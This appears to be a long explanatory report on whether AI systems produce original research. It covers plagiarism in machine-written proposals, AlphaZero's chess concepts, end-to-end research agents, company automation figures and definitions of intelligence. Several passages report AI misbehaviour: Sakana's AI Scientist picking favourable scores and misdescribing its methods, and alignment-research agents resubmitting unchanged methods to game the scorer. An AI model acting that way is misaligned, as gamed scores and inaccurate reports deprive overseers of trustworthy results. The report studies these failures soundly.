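A proposal can seem new because the reviewer has not read the paper it resembles. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, told 13 experts to assume that machine-written research documents were copied and to look for the originals. Of the 50 documents, 36 were newly generated proposals from a slightly cheaper version of the agent in the rating study, four were proposals that Si and colleagues had published as examples, and ten were papers by The AI Scientist, a program that writes complete research papers.

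The experts scored each document from 1, for completely original, to 5, for a method that matched one or two earlier papers step by step. A score of 4 meant that a large part of the method came from two or three earlier papers without credit. For each score of 4 or 5, Gupta and Pruthi emailed the earlier papers' authors and asked them to confirm the match. The authors confirmed 12 cases, or 24% of the 50 documents. The share rises to 36% if it includes six more cases in which Gupta and Pruthi could not reach the original authors. The experts considered only two documents completely original.

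One of the confirmed cases was a published example from the rating study, a proposal called "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification". Its method matched that of a 2023 paper but used different terms. The proposal used "resonance graph" for what the paper called a "weighted adjacency matrix", a table of how strongly items are connected. The proposal had passed the agent's own plagiarism check.

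Software did badly at finding the papers that machine-written ideas had copied. In a separate test, Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o write deliberate imitations of 480 papers. Language models detected the copying about 89% of the time when they were given both documents. When they had to find the original through a search engine, the rate fell to 51% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 69% for GPT-4o. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, detected none of the 36 imitations it was given.

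The experts' instructions may have led them to mistake resemblance for copying. In four cases the original authors lowered the score by two points or more. But the experts also had limited time and may have missed some sources. A larger problem is that the study included no human proposals. Researchers also reinvent published methods without knowing it, so these figures can't show whether machines do so more often. The study also establishes only that the methods overlap. A model may have reproduced a paper from its training data or arrived at an obvious next step that somebody else had already taken.

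### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess from only the rules and games against itself, so it had no human games to copy. It became stronger than any person. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) asked whether it had formed chess concepts that people lack, and whether people could learn them.

AlphaZero does not output its concepts, so the researchers had to extract them from the numbers inside its neural network. They started with positions in which two late versions of the program chose different moves, assuming that these positions involve something difficult. For each position, they took the line of play that AlphaZero rated highest and several lines that it had searched but rated lower. They then looked for a pattern in the network's internal numbers that was stronger in the top-rated line than in the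 others.

Suppose the network used only three numbers, which were (0.9, 0.2, 0.5) after the chosen move and (0.1, 0.3, 0.5) after a rejected one. Multiplying each number by a weight and adding the results gives a score. The weights (1, 0, 0) give 0.9 for the chosen move and 0.1 for the rejected one, so they separate the two moves. Schut and colleagues searched for weights that did this at every step of the line, and preferred sets in which most weights were zero. They treated each such set as a candidate concept.

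To test each candidate, the researchers trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it, then checked whether the weaker version chose the stronger version's moves in new positions. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates. The researchers then tried to rebuild each remaining candidate from patterns in AlphaZero's games and from patterns in human games, and kept only those that AlphaZero's games matched more closely. This removed 27% of those left.

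Four grandmasters, three of them rated above 2700, then solved puzzles based on the surviving concepts. They studied AlphaZero's answers and solved new puzzles on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct afterwards | Puzzles in each test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 12 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 12 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 12 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 16 |

Together, the four grandmasters went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. All four improved, though the fourth by only one puzzle. No comparison group practised without studying AlphaZero's answers, and the later puzzles may have been easier. Answers were scored only on whether the player chose AlphaZero's move, and some grandmasters mentioned that move in their notes but played another.

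The games show more clearly what was new. In one puzzle, AlphaZero attacked with a bishop to provoke a small pawn move, then retreated. Human players use this trick too, but AlphaZero used it to prepare a queen sacrifice several moves later. The sacrifice works only because the pawn has moved and left the enemy king weaker. In another puzzle, AlphaZero advanced a pawn beside its own king, which goes against the usual advice to keep the king safe. The grandmaster called that plan "not natural" but could follow the reasoning.

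AlphaZero had no human games to recombine, so at least some machine ideas did not come from people. But it could play millions of games and learn from the result of each one, and very few sciences offer anything similar.

### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

Johannes Kepler described the shapes of planetary orbits in the early 17th century, and Isaac Newton later explained them with a law of gravitation. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a neural network that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's law.

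They simulated ten million solar systems using Newton's laws and trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict each planet's next position. It did so almost perfectly. They then trained it further on a small number of examples to predict the force on a planet, which Newton's law gives as

F = G m₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. A model that already used this law internally should need very few examples to learn the force. Instead, its predictions were poor.

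The researchers next ran the transformer's force predictions through a program that searches for a simple formula to fit a set of numbers. They got five different formulas from five samples of solar systems, and all were wrong. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. When they gave a simpler model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered Newton's law every time.

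The comparison was slightly uneven because the transformer had to infer the masses from the orbits, and the path of a light planet around a heavy sun hardly depends on the planet's own mass. But this does not explain why the distance dropped out, because the model received the positions directly.

Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern in the board game Othello. Their models nearly always predicted legal moves, but when one model had to reconstruct the board, it often produced a wrong board that allowed the same moves as the right one. Its training rewarded only predicting the next move, and it had learned enough to do that.

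*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) attributes the failure to the transformer's design and argues that it can be fixed by building in a few general assumptions: that space is smooth, that motion is continuous, and that what happens next depends on the recent past. With these assumptions, a transformer learned the Newtonian model. The paper also reports that the length of the history available to the network affects which model it learns.

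People supplied the assumptions, but these are much weaker than the law itself, and Newton also assumed that planets do not jump from place to place. The experiments show that accurate prediction does not prove a network has discovered a law, and that a modest change in design can determine whether it does. Vafa's transformer was a small, specialised model. A current language model could write down Newton's law immediately, but only because its training data contain it.

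### Models trained only on old texts

Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reports that Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, has proposed training a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 to see whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Hassabis said that a system that did so would have general intelligence.

*Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes that telling a modern model to forget everything after a certain year, such as 1911, does not reliably remove later knowledge, especially knowledge only indirectly connected to the question. Several groups have therefore trained models from scratch on old texts.

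| Model | Latest texts | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 1.2 billion |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion |
| GPT-1905 | 1905 | 3.3 billion |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion |
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion |

Willison (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, names the makers of Talkie as Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford. They trained it on 260 billion tokens of English text, and their own announcement, also titled *Introducing talkie*, calls it the largest such model they know of. Talkie's cutoff is too late for Hassabis's test because it learned from texts that appeared well after general relativity. TypewriterLM's cutoff is closer to the date he proposed.

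Michael Hla built GPT-1900 to find out whether a model could work out modern physics from older texts. AI Productivity's *Can an LLM Trained Only on Pre-1900 Text Rediscover Modern Physics?* describes a training set of about 22 billion tokens from books and newspapers, from which Hla removed references to Einstein and quantum mechanics. His model card, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, states that the standard version still includes some later data. Hla therefore trained a separate version on more strictly selected data. A correct answer from the standard version would prove little, since it might have been among the later texts. He also made *GPT-1905*, whose training texts include Max Planck's early work and Hendrik Lorentz's theory of the electron but stop just before special relativity.

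Later knowledge can also enter less obviously, through the software that turns scanned books into text. Modern AI programs that do this sometimes insert present-day facts, so Talkie's makers used older text-recognition software. Researchers can look for leaks by comparing how well a model predicts texts from before and after its cutoff. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) reports that TypewriterLM needs about 1.24 bits to encode each byte of earlier text and 1.60 for later text. The model clearly predicts the later texts less well, but an average like this could easily hide a few leaked facts about physics.

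These models are also weak. *Chronologic* (2026) tests how well language models represent the past. Talkie's basic version came first when the test measured only the probabilities that models gave to candidate answers. But when models had to write their answers, Talkie's conversational version scored 22.6 on knowledge questions, against 98.2 for Gemini 3.7 Flash. If a model like this fails to find relativity, it is probably because it reasons poorly in general. Talkie's makers have announced plans for a model at the level of GPT-3, which dates from 2020, so their next model would still be years behind current systems.

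A success could also be misleading, because someone who knows about relativity knows which experiments mattered and which assumption had to be abandoned. A question such as "What if there is no ether?" gives away much of the discovery. A fair test would have to give the model the confusing mass of physics that Einstein's contemporaries faced and leave it to identify the problem.

### Sarnak's and Gowers's tests

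The number theorist Peter Sarnak has proposed a stricter version for mathematics, which Gamburd describes. In the "AlphaZero Test", a program has no access to outside data or theory, just as AlphaZero had no human games. It receives a conjecture in its original form and has to decide whether it is true. Sarnak's example is a conjecture that the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan made in 1916. Multiplying out the endless product

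x(1 − x)²⁴(1 − x²)²⁴(1 − x³)²⁴…

gives x − 24x² + 252x³ − … . Ramanujan conjectured that, for every prime number p, the size of the number in front of xᵖ is at most 2p^(11/2). For p = 2 the number is −24 and the limit is about 90.

The statement needs only school algebra, but Pierre Deligne's 1974 proof relied on a large body of geometry that others had spent decades developing. Sarnak expects a program without such theories to fail on this theorem and on most others whose proofs depend on them. If he is wrong, mathematicians would know that important statements are true without understanding why.

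No person has passed this test either. Ramanujan could not prove his conjecture, and Deligne proved it using theories that the test excludes. The test is therefore a poor way to judge whether machines are as original as mathematicians. It shows whether a machine can do without the shared concepts that people depend on, or build its own.

Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medallist, would let a program use any material, but would judge its method as well as whether its answer is correct. In August 2026 he observed that AI's successes in mathematics were mostly counterexamples, which programs found by drawing on wide knowledge and exploring unlikely paths. He would be more impressed by proofs whose methods are surprising at first but "with hindsight come to seem beautiful and natural". Gamburd notes that nobody had yet applied this test to OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, which appeared a few weeks after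 Gowers wrote. The test cannot rule out copying, because a beautiful method might come from an obscure paper in the training data, as in the cases that Gupta and Pruthi found.

### The objection that machines only recombine

Many critics accept that machines produce new results but argue that they do so only by rearranging what people already knew. Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives a precise version of this argument in *LLMs can't jump* (2026). He argues that current models are good at finding patterns in data and are quickly mastering deduction, but have no mechanism for abduction, which means forming a new hypothesis to explain something. His example of abduction is general relativity, which Einstein developed with few observations to guide him. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, wants tests of whether a model can challenge its own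 training data and ask questions that nobody else has asked.

The objection that machines only recombine existing ideas is impossible to refute in its broadest form, because every proof uses known symbols and every hypothesis uses known words. By that standard, human work would also be recombination, including Einstein's special relativity, which reuses a formula from Lorentz. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* recounts that an experiment in 1887 failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the substance that physicists believed carried light. Lorentz suggested that objects shrink slightly in the direction of travel, which would hide the effect. In 1905, Einstein discarded the ether and derived the same shrinkage from two general principles, one of which was that the speed of light is the same for every observer.

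A testable version of the claim that machines cannot create new knowledge is that they cannot introduce a principle that was missing from their sources and explains what the old ideas could not. It would count against this claim if a model trained on texts from before 1905, and carefully checked for leaks of later material, rejected the ether without a hint and derived special relativity. Critics would have to agree beforehand which ideas were already available, because otherwise they could always find a forerunner afterwards, as historians can for Einstein.

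AlphaZero is partial evidence against this version, because it developed effective plans that contradict human chess principles without learning from human games. But the rules of chess define every possible move in advance, whereas Einstein changed what physicists meant by time. The yeast system at Chalmers comes closer to forming a scientific hypothesis, but Zahavy would probably count its search for the substance that best predicted growth as finding a pattern.

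Some human discoveries pass this test, but most research does not try to. In the study by Si and colleagues, reviewers gave the human proposals less than 5 out of 10 for novelty. A machine that only recombines existing ideas could therefore still match much of what scientists do.

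## AI systems that carry out whole research projects

In the trial by Si and colleagues, people had to carry out the language model's ideas. Other groups have built systems that carry out the whole project, from the first idea to the finished paper.

### Sakana's AI Scientist

The best-known of these systems is The AI Scientist, which the Japanese company Sakana AI developed with university researchers. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada et al., 2026) describes the system, which writes machine learning papers in five stages.

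1. **Idea.** People supply a broad topic. A language model proposes research directions and checks whether they seem new.
2. **Code.** The model writes a program for the experiment. The first version of the system edited a program that people supplied, while the second writes its own.
3. **Experiment.** The system runs the program, reads the errors and results, and decides what to try next.
4. **Paper.** The model writes up the results, with figures and references.
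5. **Review.** Another program, also built on a language model, scores the paper as a conference reviewer would.

The automated reviewer is only a rough guide. Scripps AI Enablement's *AI Scientist (Sakana)* puts the reviewer's balanced accuracy at about 69%. Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on papers that human reviewers accepted and papers they rejected, so guessing would score 50%.

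In 2025 the team submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and the workshop accepted one. The Decoder notes that such workshops accept 60–70% of submissions, compared with 20–30% at the main conferences. One acceptance in three is below the usual workshop rate, though three papers are too few to support a firm conclusion. People had chosen the topic and picked the most promising papers to submit. Sakana said that none of the three met its own standard for the main conference. It withdrew the accepted paper after review, as agreed beforehand.

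Nature published the team's account of the system in March 2026. According to The Point, peer review led the team to tone down its claims about automating the entire research process, because people had helped filter the results. The system also works only in computer science, as UBC acknowledges in *Researchers create an “AI Scientist” that conducts its own scientific research* (2026). It therefore avoids the slow laboratory work that Adam and Eve had to do.

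The first version of the AI Scientist did poorly in an independent test. *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025) reports that the program failed to carry out five of its twelve ideas because it could not fix its own coding errors. Some of the experiments that ran were flawed. One was supposed to compare four values of a setting, 2, 3, 4 and 5, but used 2 every time, which made the comparison meaningless, and the system did not detect the problem.

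Developers of rival systems later examined papers by the second version. *ScientistOne* (2026) confirmed seven errors in reported scores, the most of any system in its audit. In some cases, the system had picked favourable numbers from different stages of its search. *One Reflection Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a paper that reported using standard particle-physics simulation software, when the code had only fitted a simple formula to data it had generated itself. Rivals have an interest in finding faults, but anyone with the code can check their findings. Because a reviewer who reads only the paper cannot check for such faults, the workshop's acceptance is weaker evidence that the research was sound.

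### Unpublished questions, graded by the people who had studied them

Peer review has other weaknesses as a test of machines. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that a developer can submit many papers and report only the acceptances. Reviewers also disagree a great deal. NeurIPS, another leading AI conference, has twice assigned the same papers to two committees, and the results suggest that about half of the accepted papers would be rejected if the process were repeated.

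Kirgis and colleagues therefore tried a different test, which they call a shadow evaluation. They gave an agent the central question from each of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS but were not yet public. The original authors then graded the paper the agent wrote on their question. The agent could not have learned the answer in training or found it online, and the graders had spent months on the same question.

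One question was about the personas a language model can adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data receives data unlike the data it was trained on. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and additional computing power for experiments.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in three times, to patch a bug in the harness, to extend the deadline by a day and to ask for a more readable draft. But the original authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 on a scale where 6 is a strong acceptance.

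The graders objected more to the agent's judgement than to its technique. David Africa, who graded the personas paper, called its experiments "bizarre" and thought the agent had settled on its results after the fact. The agent had tested a few apparently hand-picked traits on a small dataset and gave little reason for either choice. Viet Nguyen, who graded the other paper, objected that the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could work. Both found the writing hard to follow, and Nguyen saw no original positive contribution.

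Judging from the logs, this may have happened because each agent began with its most ambitious hypothesis, tested it on too little data and dropped it when the test found nothing. A small test can easily miss a real effect, so the agents risked discarding their best ideas first. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

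Criticism did not help much either. The agents could send drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that Africa and Nguyen later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but they kept the same basic design. The AI reviewers also mixed serious faults with trivial ones, and the agents gave both similar weight.

The agents' initial hypotheses were close to those the original authors started with. Kirgis and colleagues also found no sign that the agents misrepresented data, and say the agents tended to abandon attractive claims in favour of negative results. The agents had trouble deciding how much evidence was enough and when to start again.

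The study used only two questions, too few to estimate a success rate. The graders knew a machine had written the papers, and they might have preferred their own approach to the problem. Another run on one of the questions with a different model and harness, GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's Codex, failed in nearly all the same ways, so the harness probably didn't cause the failures. But all these models had more capable successors by late 2026, and the team planned to repeat the test with some of them.

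### Automated alignment researchers

Agents do much better when a program can score each attempt. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents to correct ten kinds of unwanted behaviour in language models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and jailbreaks (in which a user tricks a model into answering a harmful request).

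Five agents, each running Claude Opus 4.8, worked on one behaviour at a time. An agent read a survey of earlier methods and a leaderboard of results so far, then wrote a short paper describing a new training method. Another copy of Claude checked that the code matched the paper and broke no rules. The agent then trained a small language model for about 30 minutes, and a separate program scored it on several tests. The agents repeated this for up to 48 hours and could build on one another's results.

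The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before).

If training raised a model's score from 0.4 to 0.7, and 1 was perfect, the method had closed half the gap. The program combined the results from different tests with a geometric mean, which for two tests is the square root of their product, so an agent could not do well by fixing one test and neglecting the rest. A method that closed half the gap on both tests scored 0.5, while one that closed 0.9 of the gap on one test and 0.1 on the other scored only 0.3, although its ordinary average was the same.

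For all ten behaviours, the top-ranked method also improved the model on a test that the agents had never used. To compare the agents with people, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had worked in AI safety for two and a half years on average. The researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and their ideas covered seven of the ten behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

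Chen and colleagues warn against treating this as a direct contest. The agents could see their scores and try again, but the researchers could not revise their ideas. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 scored methods, and because scores vary by chance, it is probably slightly inflated by luck. For three of the seven behaviours, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's general abilities, so almost any improvement would have won.

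A second comparison is fairer on this point. The team ran the agents 30 times with a researcher's idea and 30 times with a direction the agents chose. The human ideas did not improve the results. Current agents may therefore need little human guidance on this kind of problem, though people had already done an important part of the work by defining the behaviours and choosing the tests.

Some agents cheated, and Chen and colleagues excluded 2.4% of 1,601 runs, including some in which an agent resubmitted an unchanged method hoping to score higher by chance. They could catch this because they knew what an honest run should look like. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that important parts of alignment research have no such test, and that people and agents could both overlook systematic errors in results that look convincing. The success of Chen's agents does not answer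 this argument, because the team deliberately chose problems with measurable outcomes.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic report about their own research

AI companies have the most experience of using agents in research, but they mostly measure it themselves. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) that it had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

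The same month, Anthropic introduced its R&D Automation Index, which uses a scale from Epoch AI. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that level 0 means no AI involvement. At level 3, the AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, where Anthropic says Claude "leads", the AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Level 5 is full autonomy, which Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes as identifying a problem, solving it and deploying the solution without people. Anthropic reported no work at that level.

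| Measure | What it counts | Who rated it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| R&D Automation Index | Share of Anthropic's AI research and development in which Claude "leads" | Anthropic, using its own models | Under 1% in February 2026, 26% in August |
| Unaided tasks at OpenAI | Share of research tasks that agents finish without people | OpenAI | Tasks of 2–4 hours: 23% in March 2026, 46% in October. Tasks of 4–8 hours: 13% in March, 35% in October |
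| Pace of improvement at Anthropic | Growth in benchmark scores since October 2025, relative to the earlier rate | METR, from Anthropic's data | 1.9 times as fast |

Anthropic based its ratings on internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky. Claude might, for instance, overrate its own part in a project. These problems are not enough to dismiss a rise from under 1% to 26%, but they make the exact share hard to trust.

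OpenAI's figures for unaided tasks, which Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, are easier to interpret. In October, 65% of the longer tasks either failed or needed a person. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex programming tasks on the software that runs trained models. In the six months before OpenAI's September report, more than half of the successful runs on tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, according to irtafax's *OpenAI заявила, що її AI-агенти вже виконують у 3,1 раза більше роботи*.

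The amount of work agents do is weaker evidence of their autonomy. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents did 3.1 workdays' worth of work for every eight hours of human labour, but rarely did any high-level planning. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic similarly judged in June that Claude matched skilled people at running an experiment someone had specified, but that large gaps remained in choosing goals.

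In a public document in August, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in a private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, then spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was improving its models about 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. In a separate review of Anthropic's August report, METR finds it plausible that the company's models had already crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research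 in July.

The estimate depends heavily on how METR analyses the data. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and falls to 1.4 when models from all developers are included, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The benchmarks cover tasks that are easy to check, so they may exaggerate the real improvement. Outsiders also cannot examine most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

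The pace of research could double without machines doing the research alone. METR was told that Anthropic's staff mainly use AI as an assistant, though it saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. McCandlish, whose reply appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), says METR found that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself.

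### Publication records

Outside AI companies, the broadest evidence comes from published papers. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, used a language model to identify which of 41.3 million natural science papers used AI. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not and received nearly five times as many citations. But research that used AI covered a range of topics about 5% narrower, and scientists engaged with one another's work 22% less.

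The figures for individual scientists do not prove that AI made them more productive. Scientists with more money, colleagues or ambition may adopt new tools sooner, and they would probably publish more anyway. The number of papers is also a poor measure of discoveries, since a scientist can split one finding across several papers.

Hao and colleagues link the narrowing to AI drawing scientists towards subjects that already have plenty of data, where it is most useful. Chen's agents showed at most a faint version of this pattern, as the variety of their methods fell only slightly while their scores rose. Most of the 41.3 million papers date from before language-model agents, and "AI" in them usually means software that finds patterns in measurements. Agents that choose their own questions could widen the range of topics or narrow it further, but these records are too early to show which.

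## What general intelligence means and whether it exists

The research agents in the previous section ran experiments competently but often misjudged which ones mattered. Whether they outthink a human scientist depends on how much weight each ability gets. A definition of general intelligence could settle this, but there are many. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) cites a survey that had collected more than seventy definitions of intelligence two decades earlier.

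Psychologists have long used the term in a narrower sense. Charles Spearman found that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and he called the common factor g, for general intelligence. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that AI researchers have debated artificial general intelligence, or AGI, largely without reference to this work. But g describes differences between people, so it does not measure the range of problems human thinking covers or provide a way to compare a person with a machine that has very different strengths.

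### The Legg–Hutter measure

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, tried to define intelligence for any agent, by which they mean anything that acts and receives information in return, whether a person, an animal or a program. They combined psychologists' definitions into one: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then wrote it as a formula:

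Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(μ,π)

- π is the agent, or more exactly the rule by which it chooses each action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, which answers each action with an observation and a reward. One of their examples is a game in which the player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and wins a dollar for each correct guess.
- V(μ,π) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1.
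- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A trillion zeros in a row have a very short program, while a trillion random digits almost certainly do not.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it, so simple environments count most.
- Σ means that the results are added up over every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward stays within the scale.
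- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

Suppose there were only two environments, a coin game with a 2-bit program and chess with a 5-bit program. The coin game would have a weight of 1/4 and chess a weight of 1/32. Real programs would be much longer, but the arithmetic is the same.

| Agent | Reward in the coin game | Reward in chess | Υ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learner | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8/4 + 0.2/32 ≈ 0.206 |
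| Chess specialist | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1/4 + 1.0/32 ≈ 0.056 |

Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, could only play chess. By Legg and Hutter's measure, a simple program that learns by keeping a table of which actions have worked would be more intelligent than Deep Blue, although much worse at chess.

No program can calculate K exactly for every environment, so the formula defines intelligence but can't be used as a test. Nobody knows what a human being would score, but Legg and Hutter suspect it might not be especially high, because much of the brain specialises in processing information from the human senses.

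A deeper problem with K is that the length of a program depends on the programming language, or in the theory's terms on the reference machine that runs it. Changing the machine alters K by at most a fixed number of bits, which hardly matters when K is large and we only want to know how complex something is. But in Υ those bits are in the exponent, so a difference of three bits changes a weight eightfold. Suppose a different reference machine has the rules of chess built in, so that chess takes 2 bits and the coin game 5. The ranking of the same two agents then reverses, with the simple learner scoring 0.8/32 + 0.2/4 = 0.075 and the chess specialist 0.1/32 + 1.0/4 ≈ 0.253.

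Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved how extreme this effect can be. For any agent that a computer could run, including one that does nothing, some reference machine gives it almost the highest possible score. AIXI, the theoretical agent that scores highest on one machine, can score close to zero on another. Leike and Hutter call the machines in their proofs unnatural but know of no satisfactory rule for choosing a natural one. Hutter is also one of the measure's inventors.

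Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight and justify this by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects that justification.

Leike and Hutter also proved that, across all the environments a computer could simulate, no agent does at least as well as another in every environment and better in some. If two agents act differently at some point, one can construct an environment that leads up to that point and then gives full reward forever for one agent's choice and none for any other. Such an environment is contrived, but it keeps the other agent from winning everywhere. By this standard, a machine could never outdo people in every possible environment, nor could people outdo a program that does nothing.

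### The no-free-lunch theorem

A similar limit applies to learning from examples. The no-free-lunch theorem states that if all possible problems are equally likely, every learning method has the same average error rate on cases it has not seen. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives a simple version in which this rate is (k − 1)/k for k possible labels, so with two labels every method is wrong half the time on average.

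The smallest case has only one unseen point. Suppose a learner has to label mushrooms as edible or poisonous. It has been told that mushrooms A and B are edible and has to label C, which could be either.

| Possibility | A | B | C | Guess "edible" | Guess "poisonous" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Edible | Edible | Edible | Right | Wrong |
| 2 | Edible | Edible | Poisonous | Wrong | Right |

If the two are equally likely, the learner will be right half the time whether it follows the pattern, goes against it or tosses a coin. The examples don't help here because the assumption makes the label of C independent of the labels of A and B. The same argument applies to every other unseen mushroom.

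A learner that did at least as well as its rivals on every problem, and better on some, would have a higher average. The theorem shows that no learner has a higher average, so no person or machine can be superior across all possible problems.

The result depends entirely on treating all problems as equally likely. Lattimore and Hutter point out that on this assumption, a thousand years of blue skies would give no reason to expect a blue sky tomorrow rather than a green one. Nearly all the problems in such an average have no pattern to learn. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) cites a standard bound showing that at most one in 512 random strings of labels has a description at least ten bits shorter than the string itself.

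Real problems, however, usually contain patterns. Goldblum and colleagues used trained neural networks to compress the labels in real datasets and shortened most of them considerably, which would be practically impossible if the labels were random. They also rearranged tables of data, including records of airline delays, into images and gave them to a type of network designed for photographs. The network still had a bias towards the correct labels over random ones, although the images looked nothing like photographs. A single method with a bias towards simple patterns can therefore work in many fields.

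Legg and Hutter answer the theorem in much the same way. Υ gives simple environments more weight, so the assumption of equal likelihood does not hold. Lattimore and Hutter proved that if simple problems are more likely, some learner does better than chance, but they call this result "extremely weak" because the advantage may be tiny. The mathematics therefore does not rule out a machine that outperforms people on every kind of problem that matters to them, though only tests can show whether one exists.

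### Learning a skill and having one

Legg and Hutter's measure, Υ, depends only on an agent's results, regardless of how it gets them. They accept that an impossibly large table of stored answers would be highly intelligent if it worked in enough environments. Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) treats skill as only the output of intelligence, since a developer can produce a skilled system by supplying unlimited training data. It defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over a range of tasks, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it has had and how far the tasks differ from that experience.

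Suppose two chess players start with the same knowledge and reach the same rating, one after 500 games and the other after five million. They are equally skilled, but by Chollet's definition the first is far more intelligent. Chollet built the ARC-AGI puzzle tests on this idea, and the next section reports scores on them.

The main criticism is that intelligence involves more than learning efficiently. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts efficient learning as a sign of intelligence but doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to it. Legg and Hutter illustrate the difficulty by asking whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. The child adapts quickly to new situations, but an adult avoids many of the child's mistakes, including mistakes in reasoning.

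*On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) adds that Chollet's definition assumes a constant rate of learning. If one student scores 60% after ten lessons and 70% after a hundred, while another goes from 30% to 95%, which of them is the more efficient learner depends on whether they are tested after ten lessons or a hundred. The paper also finds the definition too human-centred. Chollet does use human-like intelligence as his standard, but he does not claim that his definition is the only valid one.

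Other definitions are based on what a system can do. "Levels of AGI", a framework by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, grades systems by how well they perform (depth) and how many kinds of task they can do (breadth). A chess program has great depth and almost no breadth. Accounts differ on where the framework places language models. According to Aguilera Briones, they were at the first level, "Emerging AGI", and no public system had reached "Competent AGI", the level closest to most earlier ideas of AGI. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports that the framework classed them as competent narrow systems. In both accounts, the models of the time fell short of what most people had meant by AGI.

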